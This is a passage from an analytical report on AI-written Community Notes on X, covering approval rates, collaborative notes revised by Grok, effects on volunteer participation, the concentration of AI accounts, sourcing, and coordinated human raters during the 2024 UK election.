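The R Street Institute argues that X could nearly double the number of AI notes it shows if all of them received enough ratings. It considers 7,040 undecided AI notes short of ratings and assumes that, with enough ratings, X would show them as often as it shows notes with a verdict, which would add 6,193 shown notes.

That assumption is too generous, because notes with many ratings often get no verdict. Of the AI notes in Li and Bakker's trial that had at least 50 ratings, X showed 29%, raters rejected under 1%, and about 70% were still undecided. At that rate, X would show about 2,070 more notes from the 7,040. The true figure could be higher, because the institute had already set aside notes that it thought were too polarised to succeed.

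The study identified those notes by the label FIRM_REJECT in X's data, but it describes the label inconsistently. Its introduction says that support from the other side could still rescue these notes, while a later section says that additional ratings could not. The introduction is more consistent with X's published formula, in which new approval from the other side can raise a note's score and move its factor towards zero. Nothing in the formula itself makes a block permanent.

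The institute also gives two explanations for why X blocks these notes. The first is that only raters from one side have reviewed the note, as with Note A in the earlier example. More raters could help such a note, since nobody yet knows what the other side thinks. The second is that a sizeable minority objects, as with Note B, in which case more ratings would probably just confirm the split. The projection needs to separate these two groups of notes, but the institute treats the label as a single polarisation filter.

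The institute also calculates that AI notes needed 304 ratings for every note shown, compared with 908 for human notes, and concludes that AI notes use raters' time three times as efficiently. As with the Community Writer's similar figures, part of that advantage may come from the choice of posts.

### Notes on jokes and opinions

The clearest weakness of AI notes is that many of them correct posts that don't need correcting. Raters who mark a note "not helpful" can select "note not needed" as a reason. In the R Street Institute's data, they did so for 50.6% of such ratings on AI notes and 42.4% on human notes. The institute gives examples of rejected AI notes that were accurate but beside the point:

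- One correctly identified where a meme character came from, when the post was a pop-culture joke.
- Another correctly said that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany. The post was about the discussion at the conference, not about where the person was.
- A third gave the precise source of a viral clip that was obviously entertainment.

These notes take up raters' time even though few readers see them. Raters called AI notes unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months, which is about one in six ratings on AI notes. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as the institute assumes, those ratings took about 6,900 hours.

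Raters call AI notes "not needed" more often than human notes, and the choice of posts can't fully explain the gap. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, raters chose "not needed" in 36.6% of the "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful" ratings of AI notes, and in 25.7% of those ratings of human notes. If the only issue were that the post was a joke, the complaint should apply about equally to both. Raters may find an AI note unnecessary because a human note has already made the point, or because the AI note corrects a minor detail. They can also use the tag to defend a post. For example, a politician's supporter may well choose it for a correction of the politician, regardless of the correction's content.

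Li and Bakker tried to prevent unnecessary notes. Their AI note writer checked whether the account was a parody and how people had replied, and they told it not to write a note if it was unsure. It still often took jokes, satire and personal opinions too literally.

A stricter filter would also lose useful notes. Of the posts that their AI writer skipped as not needing a note, 7.8% later got a human note that X showed, as did 12.2% of those it skipped because it couldn't find enough evidence. Volunteers wrote notes on 94% of the sports posts in that second group, so the AI writer was clearly missing information that people could find or already knew. Mahadevan's bot declines most posts, and readers can look for this kind of mistake in its public log.

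The institute found that X showed 25.9% of AI notes about satire and jokes, compared with 6.6% of human ones. That seems to contradict the findings above, since it makes satire look like one of AI's strengths, but the institute sorted notes by keywords in the note, not by looking at the post. The category therefore includes notes such as "this is from a satire account," which both sides can easily agree on, but not notes that mistake a joke for a serious claim and correct it.

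Bridging handles this weakness fairly well. People on both sides can usually recognise an obvious joke, so they agree that a note on it is pointless, and X doesn't show the note.

### Whether the notes are true

All of these studies measured whether raters approved of the notes, but none checked whether the notes were true. There seems to be no independent audit of the AI notes that X has shown, so nobody knows how many of them are wrong.

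The reasons raters gave for their ratings are the closest thing to a measure of accuracy. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources (58.2% against 51.2%) and unbiased language (48.3% against 45.5%). Raters who criticised AI notes complained less often about tone and sourcing than those who criticised human notes, but they called the notes incorrect about as often (24.0% against 22.6%). Because AI notes drew less criticism overall, raters called them incorrect in a smaller share of all ratings.

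One would expect that pattern if AI notes were better written than human notes but no more accurate, or if most raters never checked the notes' accuracy and used "incorrect" to express disagreement.

To test whether simple features of the text explained the ratings, Li and Bakker adjusted for each note's length, number of links, reading difficulty, emotional tone and toxicity. The AI advantage among centrist raters fell only from 0.104 to 0.088, so AI notes' greater length and larger number of links are not the main reason these raters preferred them. This is some evidence against the idea that raters prefer AI notes because they are more polished, but the measures don't capture a confident tone or a sentence that sounds well supported and isn't.

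A later version of *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) concludes that raters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy. The paper assembled about 1,200 notes on health posts that raters had either approved or rejected. Its method checks whether the evidence is relevant, then whether the note presents it correctly, and only then whether the note is helpful. If raters make this mistake with notes in general, language models stand to benefit more than most volunteers. Health is also the subject on which Li and Bakker's writer had its largest advantage.

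More reassuringly, medical professionals rated 98% of a set of COVID-19 notes accurate, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. But the site is summarizing someone else's audit, which did not cover AI notes. Established medical facts are also easier to source than claims about recent news.

Some AI notes contain errors before rating. CJR found one that said an incident in September 2025 had happened after Donald Trump's presidency ended in January 2021, and another that called Trump a private citizen during his second term. Raters kept both from being shown. This is good evidence that raters catch mistakes that anyone who follows the news would notice, but little evidence about whether they catch a wrong date or a misread report that they would have to open the source to find. Both notes came from 2025 systems, and current models may well make fewer such mistakes.

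Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) also worried about factual errors in AI notes. They expected AI writers to produce more notes, and faster, but wanted people to review them. Their answers are expectations and don't measure how often AI notes are wrong.

Researchers could feasibly audit shown notes by AI and human writers. They would match the notes by helpfulness score and subject, hide who wrote them, and have experts check every source. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other contained a serious error, about 435 notes from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tracker has counted 11,876 shown AI notes, so there are plenty to choose from. The experts would be the main expense, since each note would need several of them because Zhou and colleagues' experts often disagreed.

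The audit should also include undecided and rejected notes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, volunteer-written notes with higher scores tended to be more accurate. Repeating the comparison with AI notes would show whether the same is true of them. If accurate and inaccurate AI notes received similar scores, raters' agreement would be of little use to readers in deciding which ones to believe.

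## Notes drafted by a model and revised from human suggestions

Raters can stop X from showing a faulty AI note, but they normally can't correct it. With collaborative notes they can try to, because Grok revises its drafts in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. Later versions score higher than first drafts. But X shows far fewer collaborative notes than notes by AI writers or people working alone, probably mainly because collaborative notes get too few ratings.

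### The revision cycle

A contributor starts the process by requesting a note. At launch, only contributors with top-writer status could do so, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). De and colleagues put the requirement at a "writing impact" of at least 10. This score rises when X shows a contributor's notes and falls when raters reject them. *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) reports that posts had to be in English and that contributors needed a writing impact of at least 2 to suggest changes. X later lowered the requirement for requesting a draft to a writing impact of 5 and let anyone able to write notes suggest changes unless their writing impact was negative.

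De and colleagues describe what happens after a request:

1. The system collects the post, its replies, any images or video, and any existing notes. Grok assesses the post's accuracy, checks sources and media, and writes a draft.
2. Filters discard drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or get a low accuracy estimate from a language model. If a draft fails, the system tries again, up to ten times.
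3. Contributors rate the draft like any other note and can add a suggestion in their own words. X needs at least five ratings to calculate a score.
4. The system considers writing a new version. It checks whether the story has changed, whether to adopt any suggestions, and whether the new text differs enough from the old. It replaces rejected versions fairly readily. If X is already showing a version, the bar for replacing it is very high unless the note turns out to be inaccurate.
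5. People who made suggestions learn whether the system adopted them and why. The note's status locks after two weeks without a change.

Unlike most of the Community Writer's filters, the accuracy filter does not select for predicted approval. But any filter is more likely to let a bad draft through when there are repeated attempts. If Grok wrote only inaccurate drafts for a post and the filter wrongly passed one in ten, the chance of at least one getting through in ten attempts would be about 65%.

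Revision also gives each post several chances at approval. Suppose a mediocre note has a 3% chance of winning over both sides by luck. If the system replaces it four times with equally mediocre versions, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 14%. The system mostly stops revising once a version succeeds. Agreement on a fifth version is therefore weaker evidence of quality than agreement on a first, unless the revisions have improved the note.

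### What people suggest and what Grok adopts

In De and colleagues' data, 19,146 note versions on 10,600 posts received 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Only about 5% of these were written suggestions, or roughly one for every two versions. Two of the researchers developed categories from a sample, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then sorted the rest. Its labels agreed well with human labels on the type of suggestion.

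| Type of suggestion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes a claim in the note | 40.1% | The full clip shows that the speaker meant Israel |
| Comments on policy or on whether the post needs a note | 21.4% | "Note not needed" |
| Adds or requests context | 15.7% | The post confuses net worth with cash |
| Criticises the sources | 7.3% | Wikipedia is not reliable enough |
| Expresses an opinion or moral judgement | 6.7% | An accusation that the note defends a paedophile |
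| Objects to AI | 4.8% | A demand to delete the note and stop AI notes |
| Edits wording or layout | 4.1% | Put the sources on a new line |

Grok adopted, in whole or in part, 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the edits to wording or layout. It also adopted factual corrections and added context at some of the highest rates. It adopted only 4% of objections to AI and 1.2% of value judgements. These rates depend on the judgement of another model, Grok 4.20, which compared each suggestion with the old and new versions of the note. The researchers used X's own prompt, which tells the model to answer "no" if in doubt, so the rates may be somewhat low.

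Ignoring insults and personal opinions seems right. Objections to AI are harder to handle, since no rewrite by Grok can satisfy someone who doesn't want Grok to write notes. Rewriting also can't resolve "note not needed", which R Street Institute found to be raters' most common criticism of AI notes in general. A better source or a clearer sentence doesn't answer the objection that a joke needs no correction. The cycle De and colleagues describe has no step for withdrawing a note, so people who think a note is unnecessary have to rely on their ratings.

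Challenges to a note's claims matter more for accuracy. One contributor pointed out that a video was from October 2024, not 2026, and named its original creator and the district of Tokyo where it was filmed. Human suggestions are most useful when they supply details like these, which a model's search may miss. But Grok judges whether a challenge to its own draft is correct, and it may reject a valid challenge for the same reason it made the mistake.

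Grok has discretion over suggestions that it doesn't have over ratings. X applies the same published formula to every rating, and approval from one side isn't enough for a note to be shown. Suggestions face no such test, so Grok can rewrite a note because of one person's comment, or leave it alone despite several comments from both sides. Raters still decide whether X shows the note, but they can't approve a correction that Grok never makes. De and colleagues measured how often Grok adopted suggestions, but not how often the rejected ones were right. Experts could check a sample of the rejected factual challenges, many of which include a name, date or place to look up.

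### Whether revision improves the notes

De and colleagues found that both the last version and the highest-scoring version of a collaborative note scored significantly higher than the first. The highest-scoring version's gain is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because the best of several noisy scores will usually beat the first even if the note never improves. The last version's gain is better evidence, but chance could produce some of it too, since the system is quicker to replace versions that raters dislike.

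Suppose every version of every note has a true score of 0.20, but the measured scores vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the system replaces only versions that score below 0.10, those versions will average about 0.05 and their replacements will average about 0.20. Scores will seem to rise by about 0.15, even though no note has improved.

Some of the improvement is probably real. Notes that went through seven or more versions gained more than those with two or three, though their scores often fell between versions. But posts with many versions may have attracted more attention or started with worse drafts.

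To find out which suggestions helped, the researchers examined 285 of the roughly 8,500 revisions (about 3%). In these, Grok had adopted at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. They adjusted for the earlier version's score and the number of suggestions, which should remove much of the chance effect described above. The table shows the main differences in score change.

| Feature of the revision | Difference in the change in score |
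|---|---|
| Adopted a challenge to a claim | +0.085 |
| Adopted a comment on policy or need | +0.086 |
| Adopted an edit to wording or layout | +0.081 |
| Had a suggestion from an especially active rater | +0.037 |
| Had a suggestion from a rater beyond 0.5 on either side | −0.034 |

The last row means that scores rose less when an ideologically extreme rater was among those making suggestions, not that the notes got worse. This makes sense if such raters ask for changes that the other side dislikes. But the two rater effects are small, and with about a dozen features tested, one of the weaker results could easily be due to chance.

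The gain from comments on policy is odd, since a comment such as "note not needed" gives Grok nothing to add. The category also includes comments on which language to use and what belongs in a reply, and Grok may have adopted mostly those. Grok adopted criticisms of sources fairly often, but they brought no statistically clear gain. There were so few revisions of each type that the analysis could have missed a real gain.

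Edits to wording or layout raised scores about as much as factual challenges did, so a higher score after revision may mean that a note is more accurate or only that it is easier to read. The researchers recommend choosing suggestions partly by what has raised scores in the past, instead of relying entirely on a language model. That would limit the model's discretion, but it would give edits to wording or layout nearly the same priority as factual challenges.

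All 285 revisions included an adopted suggestion, so the analysis can't show whether suggestions work better than letting Grok rewrite the note unaided. X could test this by hiding the suggestions from Grok on a random half of posts and comparing the new versions' scores.

### Why X shows so few of them

Despite the gains from revision, X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI writers and 9.0% of notes by people over the same period.

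The 1.8% figure understates how often posts received a collaborative note because it counts each version as a separate note. A post with four failed versions and one success counts as one in five. If 1.8% of all 19,146 versions were shown, X showed a collaborative note on at most about 345 of the 10,600 posts, or 3.3%, which is still well below the rates for other notes.

Too few people rate collaborative notes. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for notes by AI writers and 23 for human notes. Since X rarely shows a note with fewer than ten ratings, at least half of the collaborative notes had almost no chance of being shown, however good they were.

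Revision makes the shortage worse, because X treats each version as a new note and its ratings start again from zero. Twenty-four ratings are more than twice the ten a version needs, but if the system replaces the note three times and the ratings are split evenly, each of the four versions gets only six. Most raters don't rate every version. Only 40.9% of those who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth. A version can also be rejected after about five ratings, before it has enough to succeed.

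De and colleagues suggest carrying ratings forward from one version of a note to the next. Ratings from people who rate both versions would show how much opinion has shifted, and the system could adjust everyone else's earlier ratings accordingly. X could also notify earlier raters when a new version appears. But people may be more likely to return and approve the new version if Grok adopted their suggestion, in which case the adjustment would make that version look better than it is.

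The shortage of ratings may not explain the whole gap. Even if every collaborative note that X showed was among the half with the most raters, X would have shown a note on at most 6.5% of those posts. Many of these notes may have had their ratings spread over several versions, so this rate doesn't prove that the notes were worse. Comparing collaborative notes with other notes that had similar numbers of ratings per version would be more useful.

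The posts may also have been harder. On 76.5% of them, nobody else had proposed a note, either because the claims were difficult to check or because few people saw the posts. The researchers see it as a benefit that collaborative notes reach posts other writers leave alone. Of the posts where X showed a collaborative note, 65.9% had no other note showing. But that is at most about 230 posts in three months, while the Community Writer had about 3,600 notes shown in four weeks of June. Some of the posts with only a collaborative note might also have had a human note if the experienced writer who requested the draft had written one instead.

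Distrust of AI is another possible cause. The researchers suggest that some contributors are reluctant to work on AI notes, and that others feel they are expected to write a suggestion. Contributors objected to AI in 502 suggestions, so some feel strongly about it, but that count doesn't measure how many stay away for that reason.

### Experienced and polarised raters

People who rated collaborative notes had given an average of 936 ratings, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. Among the raters of collaborative notes, 83.3% had earned the ability to write notes themselves. They were also more politically polarised. De and colleagues measured polarisation with a coefficient that rises as a group splits into two clusters, and found values of 0.664 for raters of collaborative notes and 0.551 for raters of other notes. A group spread evenly across the political spectrum would score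 about 0.556, so the raters of collaborative notes were clustered towards the two ends.

A polarised group of raters is not necessarily a problem for bridging, because agreement between committed raters on the left and right may be harder to get, and so more impressive, than agreement between moderates. But it will also be rarer. In Li and Bakker's trial, the advantage of AI notes was largest among raters near the centre and disappeared towards the extremes, so a group with fewer centrists would probably approve fewer of Grok's drafts. This may partly explain why X shows so few of them.

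Veterans also make most of the suggestions, so the same imbalance affects the wording of notes. This is partly because X initially accepted suggestions only from people with successful notes. Yet suggestions from raters who had been in the programme longer, or who could write notes, were not significantly more useful once the analysis controlled for the note's earlier score and the number of suggestions. Newer contributors might therefore help as much as veterans, and De and colleagues recommend encouraging them to take part. They also cite research suggesting that ratings from a very active minority make scores less stable.

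### The feature since May 2026

In September 2026, Miller and colleagues still described collaborative notes as a pilot and left them out of their evaluation. Keith Coleman told Engadget at launch that X might extend the suggestion process to other AI writers if it worked well, and that models could keep learning from the feedback. The interface for AI writers still has no published function for reading written suggestions.

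X's own Community Writer revises its notes without written suggestions from people. In June, X showed a note on 5.7% of the posts for which the Community Writer submitted a revision. The posts and rules differ too much for a fair comparison with collaborative notes, but the figure is not evidence that revising without written suggestions works less well.

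## What happens to human participation and to the variety of notes

An AI note can add to the notes volunteers write or replace one of them. Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as "additive", and X does show many more notes than it did before AI writing began, but it now seems to show fewer human notes.

### Shown notes before and after

The 86% rise in shown notes compares the four weeks to 1 September 2025, the day before the first AI writer started, with the four weeks to 20 September 2026. For September 2026, DiResta found that the six accounts running X's Community Writer wrote 55% of shown notes and more than 90% of all the notes that AI writers submitted. Setting the earlier total at 100 gives a rough breakdown:

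| Shown notes per day | Before AI writers | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All writers | 100 | 186 |
| X's six AI accounts | 0 | 102 |
| Other AI writers | 0 | 0 to 11 |
| Human writers | 100 | 72 to 84 |

The human figure is 84 if X showed no notes from other AI writers, and 72 if those writers wrote a tenth of AI notes and succeeded as often as X's accounts. So the number of human notes shown probably fell by 16% to 28%. Using the Community Writer's 52% share from June would put the human figure at 89 or less, but that combines data from different months. The human row also includes automated accounts outside the official interface, like the one CJR found.

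Even if AI writers caused the entire decline in human-written notes, readers still got more notes overall, because X gained between four and six AI notes for every human note it lost.

Volunteers don't seem to be writing much less. In data from the R Street Institute, they wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, and the institute concluded that AI did not appear to be displacing them. Most of the growth in AI notes came later. In June 2026, the Community Writer submitted roughly 40,000 notes in four weeks, 41% of the total, so everyone else wrote about 58,000. If other AI writers had the same share of AI notes as in September 2025, they wrote about 4,500 of those. That leaves human notes at a rate of about 57,000 a month, still within the earlier range.

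The share of human notes that are shown seems to have fallen. The Community Writer's 3,600 shown notes were 52% of June's total, which leaves about 3,300 for everyone else, or 6% of what they wrote. The institute's figure for human notes was 8.9%. Timing explains part of the gap, because Miller and colleagues recorded each note's status one day after the four weeks ended, when some late notes had not yet collected enough ratings.

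The rest could have several causes. AI writers may be covering the posts on which a note easily succeeds, leaving volunteers with harder ones. Raters may have less time for human notes now that they also rate AI ones. Or an earlier decline may be continuing. According to an October 2025 article in Indicator, the share of notes that X showed had already dropped from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, months before any AI writer began writing notes.

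### Posts that only one kind of writer covered

Miller and colleagues support their claim with figures on how often people and AI writers proposed notes on the same posts. Of the posts with a shown note in June, 42% had proposed notes only from AI writers, 30% only from people, and 28% from both. No AI note was shown on 41% of the posts. Subtracting the 30% where no AI writer proposed a note leaves about 11% where AI writers proposed notes but only human notes were shown.

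The 30% is good evidence that volunteers still find things AI writers miss. Miller and colleagues say human notes often do well on fast-moving or nuanced subjects.

The 42% is harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues think that volunteers saw the AI note, found it helpful and chose not to write another. If so, some of those volunteers would otherwise have written their own notes, which the AI notes replaced. An AI note adds to what volunteers produce only if they would not have written one for that post, and we can't tell from the overlap figures how many posts were like that.

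An AI note that takes the place of a human one needn't do any harm, since the volunteer saves time and can write about something else. But the June figures don't show that volunteers used that time to get more notes shown elsewhere. Volunteers wrote about as many notes as before, and fewer were shown.

X could measure displacement directly by keeping a random 5% of posts out of all the AI feeds for a month. If volunteers' notes were shown more often on those posts than on comparable posts in the feeds, the difference would measure how many human notes AI writers displace. The same test would show how many posts go without any note when AI writers are absent. Some posts would miss corrections they would otherwise have received.

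### Why volunteers stay or leave

The best data on volunteers comes from *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), which the researchers later updated with data to June 2026. They find that around 40,000 people a month write at least one note, a level the programme reached in the second half of 2024. By comparison, over 250,000 people edit Wikipedia each month.

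The total is steady, but turnover is high. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later. That share fell to 34% for those who started in the first half of 2024 and 31% for those who started in the second half. AI writers can't be the main cause of this decline, because most of it came before they were producing many notes.

AI writers could still reduce human participation further. Indicator's October 2025 article suggested that, because only people can rate the notes AI writers add, raters might get to fewer human notes, X might show fewer of them, and the people who wrote them might give up. As early evidence for the last step, the article reported that people whose first note was published were 5% more likely to write another.

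The updated study repeats that test with more data, comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above X's publication cut-off of 0.40 with those whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the cut-off should be about equally good, so any difference in what the newcomers do next probably comes from publication. Some notes cross the cut-off and later drop back below it, so the researchers adjusted for this using records of whether X had ever shown the note.

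About 69% of newcomers whose first note scored just below the publication threshold wrote a second note. Publication raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so publication may matter a good deal to newcomers or not at all.

Even the higher figures would leave nearly all of the decline in returning newcomers unexplained. Between March 2024 and May 2025, the share of notes that X showed fell by 4.9 points. If publication adds 9.6 points to a newcomer's chance of returning, and first notes succeed about as often as others, that fall would have lowered the return rate by about half a point, or just over one point at the top of the margin of error. Over roughly the same period, the share of newcomers who wrote a second note within four months fell 13 points, from 67% to 54%.

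This is evidence against one version of the worry about discouraged volunteers, but it covers only a person's first note. An experienced contributor who keeps finding that a bot has already written the correction may react differently. Visibility may also matter in the short run. When a fault briefly hid all notes on X in May 2025, the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. More than half therefore carried on even though nobody outside the programme could see any notes.

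Losing raters would do more harm, but there is less data on them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report 605,000 monthly active users, including raters, but don't report how that number has changed since AI writers arrived. The closest available measure is the total number of people who have ever taken part, which grew by 350,000 during 2025 and by 128,000 in the first half of 2026. The rate of new arrivals therefore fell by about a quarter, but the total doesn't show how many existing raters have stopped.

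Researchers could use X's published ratings to directly test Miller and colleagues' suggestion that AI writers help keep raters. They could count active raters each month, separately for the left, centre and right, and check whether people who rate mostly AI notes stay longer than those who rate mostly human ones.

### Asking Grok instead

AI may also be drawing people away from the programme. Users who ask Grok whether a post is true get an answer without waiting for anybody to write or rate a note. An early 2026 article in Indicator describes a working paper by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, who counted 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that asked Grok to check another post. They estimated that the total was almost 1.4 million when they included other ways of asking and requests to another chatbot, Perplexity.

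Another working paper described there, by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, estimates how Grok's launch affected Community Notes. Zhou and Hou projected the trend from the three months before the launch and compared it with the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below the projected trend.

Three months is too short a period for a reliable forecast, and anything else that changed at about the same time would look like an effect of Grok. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in proposed notes, but they say their data can't show that Grok caused it. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who only wants to know whether a post is true can get what they need from the chatbot. Other readers lose out because a chatbot's reply, unlike a note, doesn't need approval from both political sides.

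If this is right, removing AI writers from the programme would not bring back all the volunteers it has lost, because some of them, or the people who would have replaced them, now ask Grok instead.

### Who runs the AI writers

A minority of people have always written most of the notes that readers see. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues find that since January 2024 the top 1% of authors have written 36% of shown notes, and the top 7.5% have written half of them. Their figures run to June 2026, so some of the top 1% may be AI accounts. But at least 134,000 people wrote their first note in that period, so the top 7.5% includes at least 10,000 authors.

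AI writers have made note writing far more concentrated. In early November 2025, CJR found that they wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day. Later that month, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) listed the ten accounts with the most shown notes since September. One was an AI writer and the other nine were people, who together had three times as many shown notes as the AI writer. One of these people had written only 69 notes, of which X had shown 53.

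By early February the AI share averaged about 23%, and Indicator predicted that it would reach 50% by December. It passed that level in May, when Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of visible notes.

At the time, outsiders thought these accounts belonged to many different people. Indicator's May article described their operators as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The R Street Institute's study says in one place that nobody knew who ran the accounts, but its policy section says small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive ones. The institute used the second claim to argue against state regulation of AI, saying such people couldn't afford to comply.

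According to DiResta, the paper by Miller and colleagues, the code released with it and a thread by Jay Baxter revealed in October 2026 that X itself operated the bots behind most of the published notes. The code lists the past and present accounts of the Community Writer, so researchers can now recount the notes from earlier months by account owner and find out how large a share the hobbyists had.

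Miller and colleagues count 19 active AI accounts. If X's six accounts are among them, the other 13 together currently write less than a tenth of AI notes.

Besides the danger of one company misusing this position, concentration can reduce the variety of notes. Eight accounts with eight owners would probably use different models, prompts and filters, but X's six accounts run one system, partly so that the team can try out experimental features without disrupting the main service. All six are therefore likely to share any blind spot in that system.

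### Style

AI notes could become uniform in style, sources or choice of posts. The published studies provide the most evidence on style, although they mainly compare averages.

| | AI notes | Human notes | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 35.8 | 26.9 | Li and Bakker |
| School grade needed to read it | 10.0 | 7.4 | Li and Bakker |
| Emotional tone (below zero is negative) | −0.28 | −0.09 | Li and Bakker |
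| Median length in characters, with links | 363 | 245 | R Street Institute |
| Notes with at least one link | 100% | 87.8% | R Street Institute |
| Average links per note | 2.2 | 1.4 | R Street Institute |

AI notes are longer and harder to read, and they use more negative words. They aren't necessarily hostile, since software for measuring tone tends to count words such as "false" as negative. Li and Bakker's AI notes also scored lower for toxicity.

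None of this shows that AI notes are uniform, because the average length of a group of notes doesn't show how much the notes vary. Li and colleagues predicted that AI notes would settle into one "optimally inoffensive" style. The lower toxicity scores support the "inoffensive" part of that prediction, but whether the notes share one style is still untested. A test would compare how closely AI notes on the same subject resemble each other with how closely human notes do.

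Such a test should also treat each AI writer separately, because notes from one system may well resemble each other more than notes from a thousand people do. The important comparison is between all the notes raters saw before AI writers arrived and all those they see now. A new style can add variety while it is rare and reduce it once it makes up half the total.

### Sources

AI and human writers rely on noticeably different sources. Li and Bakker counted how many notes in their trial cited each website:

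| Website | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Wikipedia | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Instagram | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| BBC | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| X | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Snopes | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Grok's account on X | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The R Street Institute found much the same across all AI writers, which most often cited news agencies, broadcasters and fact-checkers. Some of their sources were from outside Britain and the United States. Of about 67,700 links, 1,020 were to Al Jazeera, 526 to the Times of Israel and 448 to the Hindustan Times.

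Whether AI notes cite a narrower range of sources than human notes depends on how links to X are counted. In Li and Bakker's data, the shares for the ten most cited sites add up to similar totals, about 45% for AI notes and 41% for human notes. But a link to X can lead to a post by any of millions of people. Without X and Grok, the remaining sites in each top ten add up to about 40% for the AI writer and 20% for people, so by that count the AI writer drew on a narrower range of publishers.

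The AI writer also chose somewhat better sources. Li and Bakker scored its sources at 3.5 out of 5 for factual reporting and the volunteers' at 3.2, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades publishers. But the ratings covered only 38% of the links in human notes, mainly because they don't include social media. An eyewitness's post might be the best available source for a note, but it would not count toward the score.

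Relying on the same few publishers is sensible when they are right, but a mistake by one news agency could appear in notes on hundreds of posts, and raters who check the link would find that it supports the note. A volunteer's link to a witness's post is especially useful when no major outlet has covered an event yet.

Links may also be losing their value as a sign of care. In the trial, human notes with more links got better ratings, but the number of links made almost no difference for AI notes. One possible reason is that a volunteer who adds a second source has usually done more work, while a model adds links to everything.

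About 35 of the 1,332 human notes in the trial cited Grok, which makes the comparison between human and AI notes less clear. The number written with AI help is probably higher, because volunteers can use a chatbot without linking to it. When a volunteer bases a note on Grok's answer and the Community Writer drafts another with a Grok model, raters see two notes that look independent but may repeat the same error.

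### Which posts get a note

Uniformity would be most serious in judgements about which posts deserve a note, because readers can't see a missing note. Researchers have also measured this kind of uniformity least.

The R Street Institute compared the reasons that writers gave for calling a post misleading, and AI writers chose every major reason more often than people did. But much of this may come from how the institute counted. The 17.6% of human notes that don't call the post misleading would have had no reason to give. If the institute's percentages are shares of all human notes, as its wording suggests, they need adjusting:

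| Reason given | AI notes | All human notes | Human notes that call the post misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 80.3% | 59.5% | 72% |
| Factual error | 67.9% | 58.1% | 71% |
| Unverified claim stated as fact | 44.1% | 34.3% | 42% |
| Manipulated media | 39.4% | 13.3% | 16% |

After the adjustment, only manipulated media still shows a large difference. The institute attributes this to AI's skill at detecting altered images, but it could equally come from which posts users flag or from models choosing this label too readily. Li and Bakker's writer had almost no advantage with raters on posts about AI-generated content, which is some evidence against the institute's explanation.

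People also write many more warnings about cryptocurrency scams than AI writers, which rarely cover the subject. The scam-detection service web3antivirus.io is among the sites that human notes cite most. Some of these warnings may come from the automated account that CJR found.

There is little evidence about languages. Indicator reported in May that AI writers were publishing in languages and on topics that reflected the bias of their setup. The Community Writer's main drafting model is told to match the language of the post, so if its notes still favour some languages, the cause is more likely to be which posts users flag and which the filters let through.

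AI writers submit no notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which has clearly changed the range of opinion among proposed notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues explain that volunteers write many such notes for each other, to debate whether a post needs correcting. If human habits have stayed the same, these notes made up only about 10% of all proposed notes in June. Raters can still mark any note as unnecessary, but they now less often see an argument for leaving a post alone.

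Coverage suffers when writers all skip the same posts. If six independent writers each take up a random 10% of the posts on a subject, together they will cover about 47% of them. Six accounts that share one filter may cover only 10%, because they all pick the same posts. Volunteers overlap too, since many of them choose the same viral posts, but they don't all apply one rule.

Researchers could estimate how far AI writers share a judgement by comparing which posts each one chose from the same feed. X would have to provide records of those feeds, because its public data includes only posts on which somebody proposed a note. With those records, researchers could also check whether volunteers are writing notes on the posts that AI writers skip. If human notes become rarer on the subjects that the Community Writer skips, readers will see fewer corrections on those subjects even while the total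 number of notes keeps rising.

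## Manipulation by raters, by note writers and by the platform

People who want particular notes shown or hidden can rate notes dishonestly or write dishonest ones, and X has means of influence that nobody else has. Bridging gives some protection against partisan raters, less against misleading writers, and almost none against a slanted choice of which posts get notes.

### Raters who get notes hidden

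A network of accounts tried to protect Conservative politicians from notes during the 2024 British election. Indicator found five accounts that worked together on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the party. The accounts voted against 97% of the corrective notes on tweets they wanted to protect, and posted notes saying "No Note Needed", sometimes with identical wording. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

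More notes than usual disappeared from these tweets. The voting record is better evidence of the network's intent than these disappearances are of its effect, because ordinary Conservative voters also dislike notes on their party's claims, and some of the notes would have lost their status anyway. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts and acknowledges that some of their objections were correct.

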